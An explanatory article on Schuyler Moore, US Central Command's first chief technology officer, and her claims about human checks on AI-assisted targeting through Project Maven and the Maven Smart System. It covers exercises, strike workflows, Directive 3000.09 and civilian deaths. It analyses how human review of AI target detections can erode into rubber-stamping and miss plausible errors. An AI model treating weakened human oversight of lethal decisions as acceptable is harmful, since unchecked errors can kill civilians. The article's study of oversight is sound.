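# Schuyler Moore on human checks in US Central Command's AI-assisted targeting

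## Schuyler Moore and the arrival of AI in CENTCOM's targeting

Schuyler Moore was the first chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs American military operations in the Middle East. Moore took the post in October 2022 and held it for more than two years, during which CENTCOM moved much of its targeting work from email and telephone to shared software and began using artificial intelligence to look for targets. In February 2024 Moore told a reporter that algorithms had helped find targets that American aircraft then bombed. Bloomberg News, in *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, called this the strongest known confirmation that the US military was using the technology this way. The military had already acknowledged using computer vision, software that detects and labels objects in images or video, for intelligence work,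 but Moore linked it to airstrikes, while insisting that a person checks every step.

Moore worked in defense policy and technology before joining CENTCOM. She was director of science and technology for the Defense Innovation Board from 2019 to 2021, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022). The board advises the defense secretary, and in those years it drafted the AI principles that the US defense department adopted in 2020. Moore then advised the House Armed Services Committee, where she wrote legislation on AI adoption, according to a biography from Defense News. Her last post before CENTCOM was chief strategy officer of Task Force 59, a naval unit in the Middle East that brings drones and AI into fleet operations.

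The command named Joy Shanaberger as Moore's successor in February 2025. The Navy had mobilised Moore, a reservist, to serve overseas, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2025). She appears to have taken no publicly announced post since then and made no further public statement about AI in targeting.

Moore described what her job involved in September 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she divides the work into advising the commander, helping teams that already had good projects, and finding the early difficulties with new tools before handing them over. Her office looked mainly for things it could deliver within twelve months, which usually meant software. "I am not the user," she said. Moore knew the tools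 and the people who worked with them, but other people approved the targets, which affects how much weight her account deserves.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The algorithms came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring commercial AI into military use, at first mainly in the fight against Islamic State. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, signed the memo creating the project's team and put a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, in charge.

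The first results were poor. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, recalled some of the errors. Models trained on pictures of things like wedding cakes mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, and one labelled a cloud as a school bus. In Somalia, an early testing ground, the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the analysts there soon stopped using it. They started using it again after the project sent someone who knew drone analysis to work beside them and an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes that no analyst had seen.

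Google worked on Maven at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor then turned to Palantir, a data analytics company, for the single map that Google had been meant to supply, on which an operator could see everything. This became the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the programme, whose products include the detection algorithms, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people see the detections and act on them. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain that computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone footage, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. The same screen shows radar, signals intelligence and the position of friendly forces. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Users can now also compare the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike,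 order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the platform.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) classes the system as an "AI-based decision-support system", software that informs or advises a person but does not itself carry out the decision. It traces the system's development to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which refined it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In those exercises, the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the output of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison sets exercises against a real war, and it measures efficiency, not how often either cell picked the wrong target.

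General Erik Kurilla, who had championed the system at the corps, took over CENTCOM in 2022 and brought elements of Maven with him, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Moore called Kurilla the software's "power user". The platform has since spread far beyond the corps and CENTCOM. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

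### From a detection to a target

The most concrete public account of how a yellow box becomes a target is the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the 18th Airborne Corps. BAS-T, short for Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting, is the part of Maven that searches satellite images. After a satellite passes over an area, algorithms search the image for the types of object they have learned to recognise, such as missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. The detections appear in the Maven Smart System for the whole staff at once. Analysts accept or reject them, and developers use these verdicts to improve the model.

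The staff then vets and validates the remaining detections against three documents the commander has already approved: a list of the targets most worth hitting, the standards a target must meet, and guidance on how to attack it. Next, the staff ranks the detections in a tool called Target Workbench, from which they go to an artillery fire-control system or an air operations centre. Chabrier-Montijo wrote that the new tools had cut this cycle from days to minutes. He was describing an Army corps, and CENTCOM's procedure may differ in detail.

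At CSIS, Moore described the same sequence from the viewpoint of a larger headquarters. The targeting process begins with a point of interest, which is something that may pose a threat, for instance because it is firing into the Red Sea. Next, in target development, a number of "very complex processes and approvals" establish whether this is a valid target on which the department might act. Still more organisations then examine the same information during nomination and approval. The last stage is execution, which also raises the question of whether the right munitions and supplies are in place. The number of people who need the data grows at every stage, and many of them are in other countries.

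Most of the formal decisions in this sequence come after the use of computer vision, which is important to CENTCOM's public position. Manson told Texas Public Radio that "points of interest" is the military's term for everything before a decision to target, so a command that uses AI to generate them can maintain that AI does not choose what to shoot. In practice, the software has been used later in the process than the term suggests. Manson also told Hendrix that the people building the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle at which a human was present. According to her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing the human at three of these points and the human was becoming a supervisor at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

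Moore said the traditional targeting process ran mainly on emailed PDFs and phone calls. One targeting specialist told her that passing data from one network to another used to take four hours and 50 people, and now took the click of a button. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then a senior operations officer at CENTCOM, described similar problems in Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War*. Approval from the defense secretary or the president could take days or weeks, and might depend on a PowerPoint file with more than a hundred top-secret photographs. By the time anyone senior opened it, the scene could have changed. On this account, speed also protects people, because an old photograph can mislead even a careful reviewer. Cogbill wanted everyone from the analyst to the defense secretary to look at the same live picture, so that they would notice if, for example,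 civilians had approached the target.

CENTCOM phased in the new tools while it was carrying out strikes. Moore's team ran them beside the old process during real operations until the users said they were ready. This was a far more realistic test than a laboratory could offer, but it relied on the users' judgment. Moore asked them whether a tool saved time, made them safer or made them more effective at their mission. CENTCOM ran separate experiments on the accuracy of its computer-vision models, but Moore gave no results from them.

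### A thousand targets in a day

The tools matured through exercises. In January 2023 CENTCOM and the 18th Airborne Corps held Scarlet Dragon Oasis, with more than 400 people in an operations centre at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and aircraft dropping live bombs. Moore wrote in *To prepare for digital warfare, the military must run more digital exercises* that algorithms had identified rocket launchers for intelligence analysts while other tools sped up the work of targeting teams. Defense One reported instead that the AI helped with repetitive office work rather than sorting through video for targets. Chabrier-Montijo's account supports Moore's, saying that the corps used Maven's algorithms there to detect training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. He added that the review process for sensitive targets had taken less than two hours, far less than Cogbill's days or weeks, although no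 lives depended on the outcome.

CENTCOM's own series, Digital Falcon Oasis, began at about the same time and ran every 90 days, the same interval the 18th Airborne Corps had used to develop the Maven Smart System. Staff from headquarters and from bases across the region used the software, reported at the end of the day what had failed, and often saw changes within hours. Moore said that early on the users and the engineers seemed to be speaking different languages. She regarded "that was the worst software tool I've ever used" as excellent feedback because it came before the command had spent years on the wrong thing.

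The short cycle also helps computer vision models keep up with changes in how targets look. A model that recognises aircraft from above may fail once somebody puts tyres on the wings, and an enemy can start covering launchers with tarpaulins within a week. If developers update the model only twice a year, it falls behind. Moore therefore set up another series, Desert Sentry, to test whether CENTCOM's staff could label new images and retrain models without an engineer's help.

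The most ambitious exercise took place in mid-2023. In *‘This capability didn’t exist 30 days ago’*, Moore said it was meant to test whether CENTCOM could "find, prioritize, approve, and neutralize 1,000+ targets" in 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, though many teams would be working at once. The 18th Airborne Corps had a higher goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. US forces later carried out strikes on the scale of CENTCOM's figure, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war on Iran in 2026.

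Moore's article is about software development. It describes intelligence analysts, airmen, sailors, developers taking frantic notes, and a director of operations who stops the exercise after each briefing so that everyone can discuss the tools. They appear as users with opinions about software. Approval comes up once, as the third verb in the question. Moore did not write who approved the targets, how many approvers there were, how long each decision took or how many proposed targets they turned down. She also did not report whether the command reached 1,000, and the article mentions AI only in a line of her biography. An opinion piece on engineering updates need not cover any of this, and the omission is no evidence that approval was careless. But a rate of 1,000 a day strains approval more than any other step, because software can speed up finding targets and passing files much more easily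 than it can speed up a person's judgement.

### After 7 October 2023

CENTCOM had run about three rounds of the series when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The war in Gaza followed, and Iranian-backed groups stepped up their attacks across the region. "October 7th everything changed," Moore told Bloomberg News. Forces that had tried out computer vision in exercises for a year began using it in operations, a shift she called "pretty seamless".

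She gave more detail a year later in DefenseScoop's *What's next for Centcom's Digital Falcon Oasis experiment series*. Her team let people choose their tools and watched which ones they used. Use of the targeting tools doubled overnight, and the team had to rebuild the computing infrastructure to meet demand. Users dropped some other tools as not ready for real operations, which counts in favour of the testing because it suggests that staff under pressure did not simply accept whatever software they had. By September 2024 Moore thought "exercise" was the wrong word for Digital Falcon Oasis, because the command was using the same software every day.

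On 28 January 2024 a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three American service members. The United States blamed militias backed by Iran and retaliated on 2 February. CENTCOM (2024) announced that its forces had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria with more than 125 precision munitions, some from long-range bombers that had flown from the United States. The targets were in seven facilities, according to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's statement in USIP's *Comments* (2024), and included command and intelligence centres and stores of rockets, missiles and drones.

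Moore's confirmation refers to these strikes. She told Bloomberg News that machine-learning algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, and that CENTCOM was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The published interview doesn't include how many of the 85 targets an algorithm found first, or how many detections analysts rejected. Intelligence officers might well have known about a large fixed headquarters for years, whereas a rocket launcher that moves between firings is much harder to find by eye. Moore said US forces were looking for "an awful lot" of launchers at the time. AI had helped to locate some of them in Yemen, as well as vessels in the Red Sea, and CENTCOM destroyed several of these that February.

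## What Moore said about human checks

In the interview that confirmed the use of AI in the February 2024 strikes, Moore also described the people who check the software. The usual shorthand for her position is "human in the loop", meaning that the system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Moore used the phrase herself, but between late 2022 and September 2024 she made five separate claims that people using it tend to treat as one. She said that a person makes the final decision, that a person checks every step involving AI, that the AI only finds possible targets, that its mistakes are easy to see, and that checking is a duty people may come to neglect. Each claim would take different evidence to refute, and some now look more accurate than others.

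### A person makes the final decision

At a Pentagon briefing on 7 December 2022, a Military.com reporter asked Moore whether AI was part of the chain "when we have to blow someone up". According to CENTCOM's transcript, *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore and Innovation Oasis Winner* (2022), she first said that CENTCOM was using AI on past data to learn which ports and vessels to watch for weapons smuggling. When the reporter asked again, she said that for strikes "we will always have a human making that decision". The reporter replied that this was understood and asked whether AI was also involved. Moore then said that AI "informs the decision making" by helping to "filter down the contacts".

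In April 2023, Moore told Fox News, "Help us make a better decision, don't make the decision for us," and said the Pentagon believed it "must and will always" have a person making the final decision. That same month, she said at an industry event that CENTCOM used computer vision to help with targeting, according to Defense One's *What's Holding Up the US Military's Use of AI?* (2023). Both statements were public well before the 2024 strikes.

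The US military still maintained in May 2026 that commanders always make the final call, according to GZERO Media (2026). A single strike that no person had decided on would make this claim false. But the claim would hold even if an officer approved a list of 300 targets without opening a file, because the officer would formally have made 300 final decisions.

Filtering also shapes human decisions by narrowing what people consider. At the 2022 briefing, Moore described a radar showing more contacts than one person could sift through. She said she would value a tool that picked out, with 90 percent confidence, the three or four most threatening. A person would then decide what to do about those, but no one would have to make a decision about the rest.

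### A person checks every step

In February 2024 Moore made a stronger claim, telling Bloomberg News that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end." She said that no algorithm simply reaches a conclusion and pushes it on to the next step. If a human only had to make the final decision, software could detect a launcher, match it to a target list, rank it and propose a missile before an officer looked at anything. On Moore's 2024 account, a person would have to check the result of each of those four steps.

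Moore's claim would be false if any AI output moved to the next stage without review. The Maven Smart System's builders told Manson about computers replacing the human at three of six points in their decision cycle, which is hard to reconcile with the claim unless someone still reviewed the output at those points. However, the builders were describing their platform, and a command can require reviews that the software does not.

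In the published interview, Moore did not say how long "checking in" took, what the checker had to look at, or whether anyone recorded how often checkers disagreed with the machine. If each check took five minutes, one round of checks on the 1,000 targets a day that Digital Falcon Oasis aimed for would take about 83 hours of work, which about ten people could do in a shift. Four rounds would take about 40 people, before counting the detections that analysts throw out along the way. The 18th Airborne Corps was proud of running its targeting cell with about 20 people. If they all worked twelve-hour shifts and did nothing else, they would have less than four minutes for each of the 4,000 checks.

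### The AI only finds possible targets

Moore also told Bloomberg News that CENTCOM used Maven's AI to help find potential targets, but not to verify them or to deploy weapons against them. In exercises in late 2023, CENTCOM had gone further and experimented with an AI recommendation engine that proposed the order in which to attack targets and the best weapon for each. Moore said such systems "frequently fell short" of people. She gave no figures, so it is unclear how wide the gap was or how CENTCOM had measured it. Her other statements are more credible because she was responsible for promoting new technology, yet volunteered that some of it did not work well enough.

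Finding a target and verifying it overlapped more than Moore suggested. She described CENTCOM's plans for AI to Fox News as "crawl, walk, run". Crawling meant having a sensor that could take a picture, and walking meant being able to tell what was in it. Running meant understanding the context: where a ship had come from, where it was going and whether that was normal. Her example at the 2022 briefing was a fishing boat in waters where people rarely fish, with no fishing gear on board. Software that flags such a boat as suspicious has already done part of the verification. The notes to CENTCOM's *CENTCAST Episode 11* (2023), a podcast interview with Moore, describe her work much more broadly as "AI-based targeting solutions".

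Moore's February 2024 description is now out of date, though later practice cannot show that it was wrong at the time. That would require evidence that CENTCOM was then using AI in operations to verify targets or choose weapons. Mande and Allen explain for CSIS that the Maven Smart System now includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Commanders could also have it rank target lists by strategic importance. These are close to the tasks at which the 2023 engine fell short. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing and validating the labels that the AI produces, so the verification part of Moore's boundary remains.

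### Mistakes are easy to see

On 28 November 2023 Moore spoke at an online event held by the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. She said AI performance was "still quite up and down", according to Washington Technology's *AI’s military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says*. She said CENTCOM might use AI for straightforward workflows where it was confident in the tool, or where "our ability to detect when it's done incorrectly is quite high". In a conflict, she said, officials would more often than not set AI aside or limit it to "very, very select contexts".

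That is a sensible way to choose tasks for an unreliable tool. Less than three months later, Moore told Bloomberg News that with AI targeting recommendations "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". She had earlier described this as a condition for using AI, and she cited no test showing that the AI in use met it. She had also told the Middle East Institute that officials usually put AI aside in a conflict, although by her later account CENTCOM had shifted Maven into real operations some weeks before that, after 7 October. The two statements are compatible if computer vision was one of the select contexts. It may well have been, because an analyst can look at the same picture as the algorithm.

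Moore was surely right about some errors. When Maven's early software labelled a cloud as a school bus, anyone who looked could see that it was a cloud. A mistake is much harder to notice when the label fits the picture but the conclusion is wrong, as when a launcher is a decoy or a building has changed hands. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children, according to Klare. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. Klare also writes that the school had got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though it is unclear whether AI played a role in the strike, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a reviewer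 who checked the target against those maps would have found no discrepancy.

Fresh data helps with this kind of mistake, and CENTCOM worked hard to get it. Moore and Cogbill wrote in Defense One's *‘Everything you see is live’ as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (2023) that the command had more than 150 live feeds, and that data in the exercise demonstrations was live or less than 24 hours old. Day-old data is much more likely to be out of date for a truck than for a headquarters building, because the truck can move.

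The belief that errors are obvious is also unreliable, because people remember the mistakes they caught and don't know about the ones they missed unless something goes badly wrong and an investigation finds them. To measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, CENTCOM would have to plant known errors among real detections, or recheck past detections with better information, and count how many errors the reviewers caught. The accuracy experiments that Moore mentioned at CSIS tested whether the model was right, not whether a person notices when it is wrong.

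### Letting users correct the model

Computer vision can also miss an object, in which case no yellow box appears for anyone to accept or reject. Moore's project for dealing with this was Desert Sentry, which she and Michael Foster, CENTCOM's chief data officer, described in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Foster cited pictures of Russian bombers with tyres on their wings. Moore called this the best example of the problem, because throwing tyres on a wing takes so much less time than training a model. In an example closer to CENTCOM's work, she said a model may be very good at finding a red Toyota, but an adversary who changes cars every day will be in a white van tomorrow.

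In June 2024 CENTCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited companies to offer a platform on which ordinary analysts and operators could build a working model in seven days or less. Under the solicitation, CDAO's *CENTCOM Desert Sentry*, users load images and label the objects they care about, and other people review the labels. The software adds altered copies of the images, trains a model on the enlarged set, and tests the model on images held back from training. The scores include precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. Analysts who reject bad detections learn something about precision but almost nothing about recall, because they aren't shown the objects the model missed.

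About 100 companies applied, and CENTCOM chose five. Moore told CSIS that five groups of users would try the models in October 2024 and grade them on usability. The vendors would not help them, because someone at a forward base might have no engineer to ask. She presented it as a hypothesis that users might be able to take a bigger part in shaping models, and said "maybe we're wrong".

This is a more active role than approving outputs, and it fits Moore's earlier statements. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom aims to be Pentagon’s AI ‘integration testbed’* (2023), she objected to developers who respond to a risk in a new product by keeping users away until they have fixed it. She thought this added risk, since "we struggle sometimes to anticipate the way that real users interact with technologies". Moore had already written in February 2023 that CENTCOM was paying for digital literacy training and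 data labelling.

A seven-day model has weaknesses. If the same analysts label both the training and test images, and they share a mistaken idea of what a covered launcher looks like, the model will learn the mistake and still score well. Reviewing the labels helps only if the reviewer recognizes the mistake. Foster called the project a "gap filler" for urgent needs, and Moore expected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's computer vision, to keep supplying models for threats that change slowly. Retraining would not have helped at Minab, because the error was in the map.

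### Checking is a duty that habit can erode

Moore made her most emphatic statement at the CSIS event on 13 September 2024. The panel had been discussing office work, specifically an Army tool to summarise documents and Navy software to help decide how to classify them. Moore said that AI should be "first triage" rather than the answer, and that users "must – must, not should, must – check the outputs every step of the way". She worried that people might otherwise develop a "muscle memory" of letting the software run and staying out of it.

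She was talking about AI in general, and none of her examples in that answer was a target. But she had used the same phrase, "every step", about targeting when she spoke to Bloomberg News seven months earlier, and people in a targeting cell form habits too. In February she had described checking as something people did, but in September she described it as something they had to be told to do. The instruction can't be true or false, but it rests on a prediction that users will check less carefully over time. That prediction would be wrong if they checked the thousandth output as carefully as the first.

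One anecdote suggests that Moore was right to worry. Manson told GZERO Media about an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on targets with little idea why the software had flagged them. His case shows that a person can be present at the end of the step, as Moore promised, and add very little, though one case cannot show how common this is.

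Alex Miller, chief technology officer for the Army's chief of staff, raised nearly the opposite concern on the same panel. He said that if a tool gives someone one really bad answer, that person may never trust it again, because nobody wants to spend time "being paranoid double-checking the answers". Miller's aim of protecting users' trust and Moore's aim of keeping them suspicious are both reasonable, but people are most likely to stop checking a tool that keeps their trust.

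### What better AI would change

Checking every step protects people only if the checker can see the mistake and is still looking for it. How much of the process the AI has taken over also matters. Suppose an algorithm produces 100 false targets and a reviewer catches 90 of them. An equally good second reviewer with separate evidence would miss about one of the remaining ten, but one with only the same picture and map may miss all ten. Moore's claim that AI did not verify targets matters because it meant that later reviewers were not simply accepting the AI's output.

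Moore's promise that a person would "always" make the final decision was a statement of policy, so it would hold however good the AI became, unless the policy changed. She explained the limit on AI recommending weapons by saying that CENTCOM's engine was worse at the job than people, a reason that would no longer apply once an engine was good enough.

CENTCOM could keep human checks at every step indefinitely, but Moore described them as current practice and did not promise that they would last. At the 2022 briefing, she had said that CENTCOM starts with heavy oversight of autonomous vessels and then begins "taking the training wheels off". She was talking about vessels that might collide with other boats, and nothing suggests that she meant strikes. But the same reasoning could appeal to a commander who is short of analysts and whose software has not made an obvious mistake for months.

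Better software may also make the remaining mistakes harder to see. A model that no longer confuses clouds with buses will make fewer mistakes, which gives reviewers less reason to stay alert, and most of the mistakes it does make will look plausible. Meanwhile there is more to review. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media, the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At five minutes each, checking 5,000 targets once would take more than 400 hours of work every day.

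## Decision support and the Pentagon's rules

The kind of system Maven is largely determines whether any Pentagon rule requires a commander to find those 400 hours. If Maven is a weapon, a detailed directive governs how the military designs, tests and uses it. The directive does not cover decision-support systems, so if Maven is one, the checks Moore described rest on broader principles, the law of war and CENTCOM's own procedures.

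### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023, seven weeks after Moore's briefing there. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a certain model.

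Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop". A person can exercise judgment long before a weapon finds its target. For example, a commander might release a drone over one valley for one hour, knowing that it will attack any rocket launcher it recognises there. The rule does not require a person to approve each engagement. No autonomous weapon could meet such a requirement, and much of the directive is a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Senior officials review most of them before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator stands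 ready to shut them off.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised policy an inadequate response to the risks of such weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the revision added ethical principles and a flowchart for officials but still did not ban building or using the weapons.

Moore's public standard was stricter. She promised a person behind every decision to strike and, by February 2024, a person at the end of every step that involved AI. That same month Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. In remarks to The Washington Times (2024), he promised instead "a responsible party who understands the boundaries of the technology" and takes responsibility for deploying it, which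 is much closer to the directive's wording. The newspaper also noted that Navy ships already carry weapons that can fire on anti-ship missiles without a human order. Moore's promise rules these out if taken literally, but she was talking about AI that advises people, and an incoming missile leaves far less time than a planned air strike.

In another respect, the directive is stricter than Moore's assurance about human checks. For weapons, it requires realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to fool the system, certified training for operators, and data sources that staff can audit. These conditions help make a human check worth having, but Moore's assurance did not specify any of them.

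### Whether the directive covers Maven

Whether the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems covers an algorithm can depend on what engineers connect it to. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, including those that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". That fairly describes Maven's yellow boxes and ranked lists, but the directive covers these functions only as part of a weapon system and excludes "systems that are not weapon systems".

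A stand-alone detector that marks launchers on a map is outside the directive, because it cannot attack anything and an analyst might use the map only to count launchers or plan a route around them. If engineers build the same detector into an armed drone, where it points out launchers to the remote pilot, it becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon system and the rules on testing and training apply. A family whose water truck looks like a launcher faces much the same danger in both cases.

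A tool that ranks approved targets is a harder case. If it were part of a weapon system, it would be semi-autonomous, provided that an operator kept control over which targets to select. If it only displayed targets on a headquarters screen, it would probably fall outside the directive. But users of the Maven Smart System can now order a strike from the platform, and in the 18th Airborne Corps the ranked targets can go straight to an artillery fire-control system. The directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's military dictionary. On a broad reading, the term covers all the equipment a weapon needs to do its job, which might include software that passes targets to a gun. A narrow reading would treat Maven as a source of information, like the PDFs that used to be emailed. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly which reading it applies.

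Applying the Pentagon's rules to Maven would change less than the people arguing over it suggest, because semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. The main effect would be to make the testing, training and audit requirements binding on Maven.

The directive clearly covers a munition that picks its own target. If its operator tells it to attack any launcher of a given type in a valley, it is autonomous and normally needs both reviews. A homing missile that an operator fires at one particular launcher is semi-autonomous, even if it locks on after launch. The definitions also depend on intention, because an autonomous weapon "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" attack only what an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous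 even though they can act autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous.

### Whether decision support needs its own rules

The directive sets testing standards for a missile's seeker but not for a stand-alone tool that helps choose the missile's target. A mistake in either can kill the same people, which is the main argument for separate rules on decision support. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Critics were concerned about software that identifies and recommends targets as well as weapons that select and engage them, because the software also shortens the time anyone has to intervene.

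An Israeli system called Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets in Gaza from their apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). An American equivalent that only produced a list of names, with no weapon involved, would fall outside Directive 3000.09, at least on the narrow reading.

A counterargument is that decision support has always had rules, because the rules bind the people who use it. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take feasible precautions, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. This applies equally to targets that software proposes, which also go through the vetting and approval that Moore described at CSIS. Martell's "responsible party" is a version of the same idea. On this view, a directive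 for targeting software makes no more sense than one for binoculars, and it would soon be out of date.

This argument is convincing about who is responsible for an unlawful strike but weaker on how anyone would discover that the software was unfit. Commanders are judged in law largely on the information reasonably available to them, so one who relied in good faith on a poor detector may have done nothing unlawful, and perhaps nobody had a duty to measure how poor it was. Officers also know roughly how binoculars fail, but they may not know how a detector does. The case for extra rules is therefore strongest for fairly routine ones, such as measuring how many of a tool's errors its users miss and recording which targets it helped to find.

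### Moore and the five AI principles

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles cover decision support because they apply to its AI capabilities in general, not only to weapons. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board drafted them while Moore was on its staff, but that alone is not evidence that she helped write them.

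Moore's claim that a person makes the final decision easily fits the "responsible" principle. That principle says personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use, so Moore again promised something more specific than the rule. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. Moore said officials often set AI aside in a conflict, so CENTCOM evidently could switch it off. She offered less evidence that people could detect unintended consequences, only her view that mistakes tend to be obvious.

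The "reliable" principle requires the Pentagon to give each AI capability well-defined uses and test it within those uses throughout its life. Moore described a defined use, finding potential targets, and CENTCOM ran accuracy experiments, but she released no results. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. That figure is hard to apply to a given strike without details of the test, but much of CENTCOM's region is desert. Moore said very little in public about the "equitable" principle, which requires deliberate steps against unintended bias. In targeting, a model might make more mistakes about pickup trucks in one country because most of its training images came from other countries.

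On 14 November 2023, Moore told an industry summit that the Pentagon sets many expectations for responsible AI, but can measure whether a model meets them only by giving it to its intended users. According to DefenseScoop, she said that bringing those users into a realistic setting early would let the department "speak with authenticity and in quantitative terms" about responsible AI. She offered CENTCOM as the place to do this because it had realistic data, users and conditions.

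This is right for human checks in particular, because a laboratory can establish how often a detector mistakes a truck for a launcher, but not how often an analyst will accept that mistake at the end of a long shift. The directive also requires realistic testing for weapons, but much of that testing comes before they are fielded. CENTCOM ran new tools beside the old process during real operations, where an uncaught error can hurt someone who never agreed to be in a trial. To describe the results in numbers, CENTCOM would also have needed to count the errors its users missed, and Moore never published such a count.

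### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

"Traceable" means that relevant personnel understand the technology and how the military operates it, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". This principle was tested by a death on the night of 2 February 2024, when US forces carried out the strikes that Moore later linked to AI.

A US strike in Iraq that night hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His family received a condolence letter, dated January 2025 and signed by the Air Force chief of staff, which contained no explanation of how he had died. That summer the Pentagon quietly released a review that acknowledged one civilian casualty in the strikes, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi.

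Airwars and The Independent then asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. Airwars treated the two answers as apparently contradictory. Both could be true if investigators found no sign of AI because they had no record that would show it, but then the first answer would be weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

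None of this proves that an algorithm picked out the car. Moore said only that algorithms had helped to narrow down the targets, and an analyst may have found this one in some other way. But two years later CENTCOM could not, or would not, say which tools had contributed to the strike, although it had announced the number of targets for that night.

It is debatable whether this breaches the principle. The wording concerns how the Pentagon develops and deploys AI and does not clearly require a log for each strike. CENTCOM could say that it complied as long as its staff understood Maven and could inspect the documentation. But auditors would have little chance of learning whether a method worked if they could not find out where the military used it.

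The missing record would not be hard to create. Analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps already use the software to record their verdicts on detections. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in 2025 that the agency had devised a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed in the target's file through approval and into the strike record, investigators could look up whether AI had helped find the car. Moore's human checks could serve the same purpose, since a person who reviews every step can also note what the AI contributed.

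### The rules in late 2026

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and must then review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment by commanders and operators.

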